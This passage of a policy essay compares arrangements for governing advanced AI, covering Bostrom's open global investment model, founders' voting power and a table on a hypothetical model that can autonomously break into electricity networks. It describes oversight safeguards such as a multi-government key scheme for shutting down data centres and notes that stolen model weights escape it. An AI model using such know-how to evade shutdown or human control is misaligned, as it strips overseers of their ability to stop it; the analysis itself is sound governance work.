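He also argues that this would be fairer than an American government project. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, shared control of AGI equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92.

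Both figures describe extreme inequality, but the calculation shows little about who controls the company. Bostrom's example includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. If these made up 1% of all shares and every other share had one vote, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Anthropic moved closer to his model when its stock market listing let many more people own part of the company, but its founders kept just over half of the votes on general matters.

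The model's biggest weakness is that it relies on the host government to keep its promise. A state that thought AI would decide the next war would be strongly tempted to take over the company with the best AI. Bostrom recognises that AGI companies might be easier targets than weapons makers, especially if they made huge profits and people blamed them for job losses.

One of his safeguards works like the locks on nuclear weapons. Foreign governments would each hold a secret key, and American data centres would keep running only while enough of those governments sent signed messages. Two-thirds of the governments together could shut the data centres down, but they could not stop a thief from running stolen model weights on other computers.

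### A model that can attack networks

Suppose testers discover that a new model can break into most electricity companies' networks without human help. The table shows what would happen next under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who learns of it | Who can stop its release | Who can order its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole military custody | Commanders, the president, perhaps eight members of Congress | President or defence secretary | President |
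| United States in late 2026 | The company, and government testers if it takes part | The company | The company, and any military customer that has the model |
| Supervised companies | The company, its regulator and outside testers | The company or the regulator | As above, but the state can compel supply |
| Centralised US project | Technical staff, auditors, the board and the president | The board, or the president by halting work | President |
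| Allied partnership | Probably the partner governments and companies | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Open global investment | The company, and the host government if its rules require it | The company or the host government | The company, or the host government through contracts and compulsion |
| Multinational project | Project leaders and founding governments | The United States, or any four founders | Unclear, perhaps the United States alone |

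Anthropic first limited the release of its Mythos model, and by June it was expanding access from about 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq. The company made both decisions itself, and a less careful company could have sold the model to anyone without breaking the June order.

The current testing scheme makes the government more likely to hear about such a model in time, but it also creates a conflict of interest. The NSA, which judges how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, also breaks into foreign networks. It may want to keep a newly discovered flaw secret and exploit it, while an electricity company would want to fix it. The June order partly offsets this conflict. According to Tom's Hardware, it directs the Treasury, a civilian department, to set up a clearinghouse that helps companies find and fix such flaws.

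Supervised companies and the centralised project would both handle the release better than the current American arrangement, because someone other than the developer could block it. They would also do better than a military custodian, which could keep the model from the public but would have no independent body to question how it used the model.

None of the five does as well at controlling deliberate use. In the centralised project, the board would have to vote before the model was connected to the internet, but it would have no technical reason to refuse if the model reliably attacked only the networks that the president chose. In the multinational project, Forethought does not list a cyberattack among the major decisions, so the United States might be able to approve one as ordinary business. Under the draft treaty, members promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, but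 enforcing the treaty is a major decision, which the United States could block. A private supplier might refuse to help with an attack, as Anthropic refused two uses of Claude, but only until the government found another supplier or compelled it.

Premise 7 is therefore false for possession and for decisions about release, because a military could get access to a model, or even its own copy, while other bodies kept the power to inspect it and stop its release. The alternatives improve much less on military custody when it comes to who decides how the model is used, because most of them leave the final decision with the same president.

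Congress could change that by requiring a second approval, perhaps from a court or a small group of legislators, before anyone used such a model in an attack. An attack that takes weeks to plan leaves enough time to get one. The armed forces would reply that they can't wait for permission while an enemy is shutting down the electricity grid, much as they argued that they couldn't wait for civilians to hand over the bombs. That is a good reason to let them defend networks immediately.
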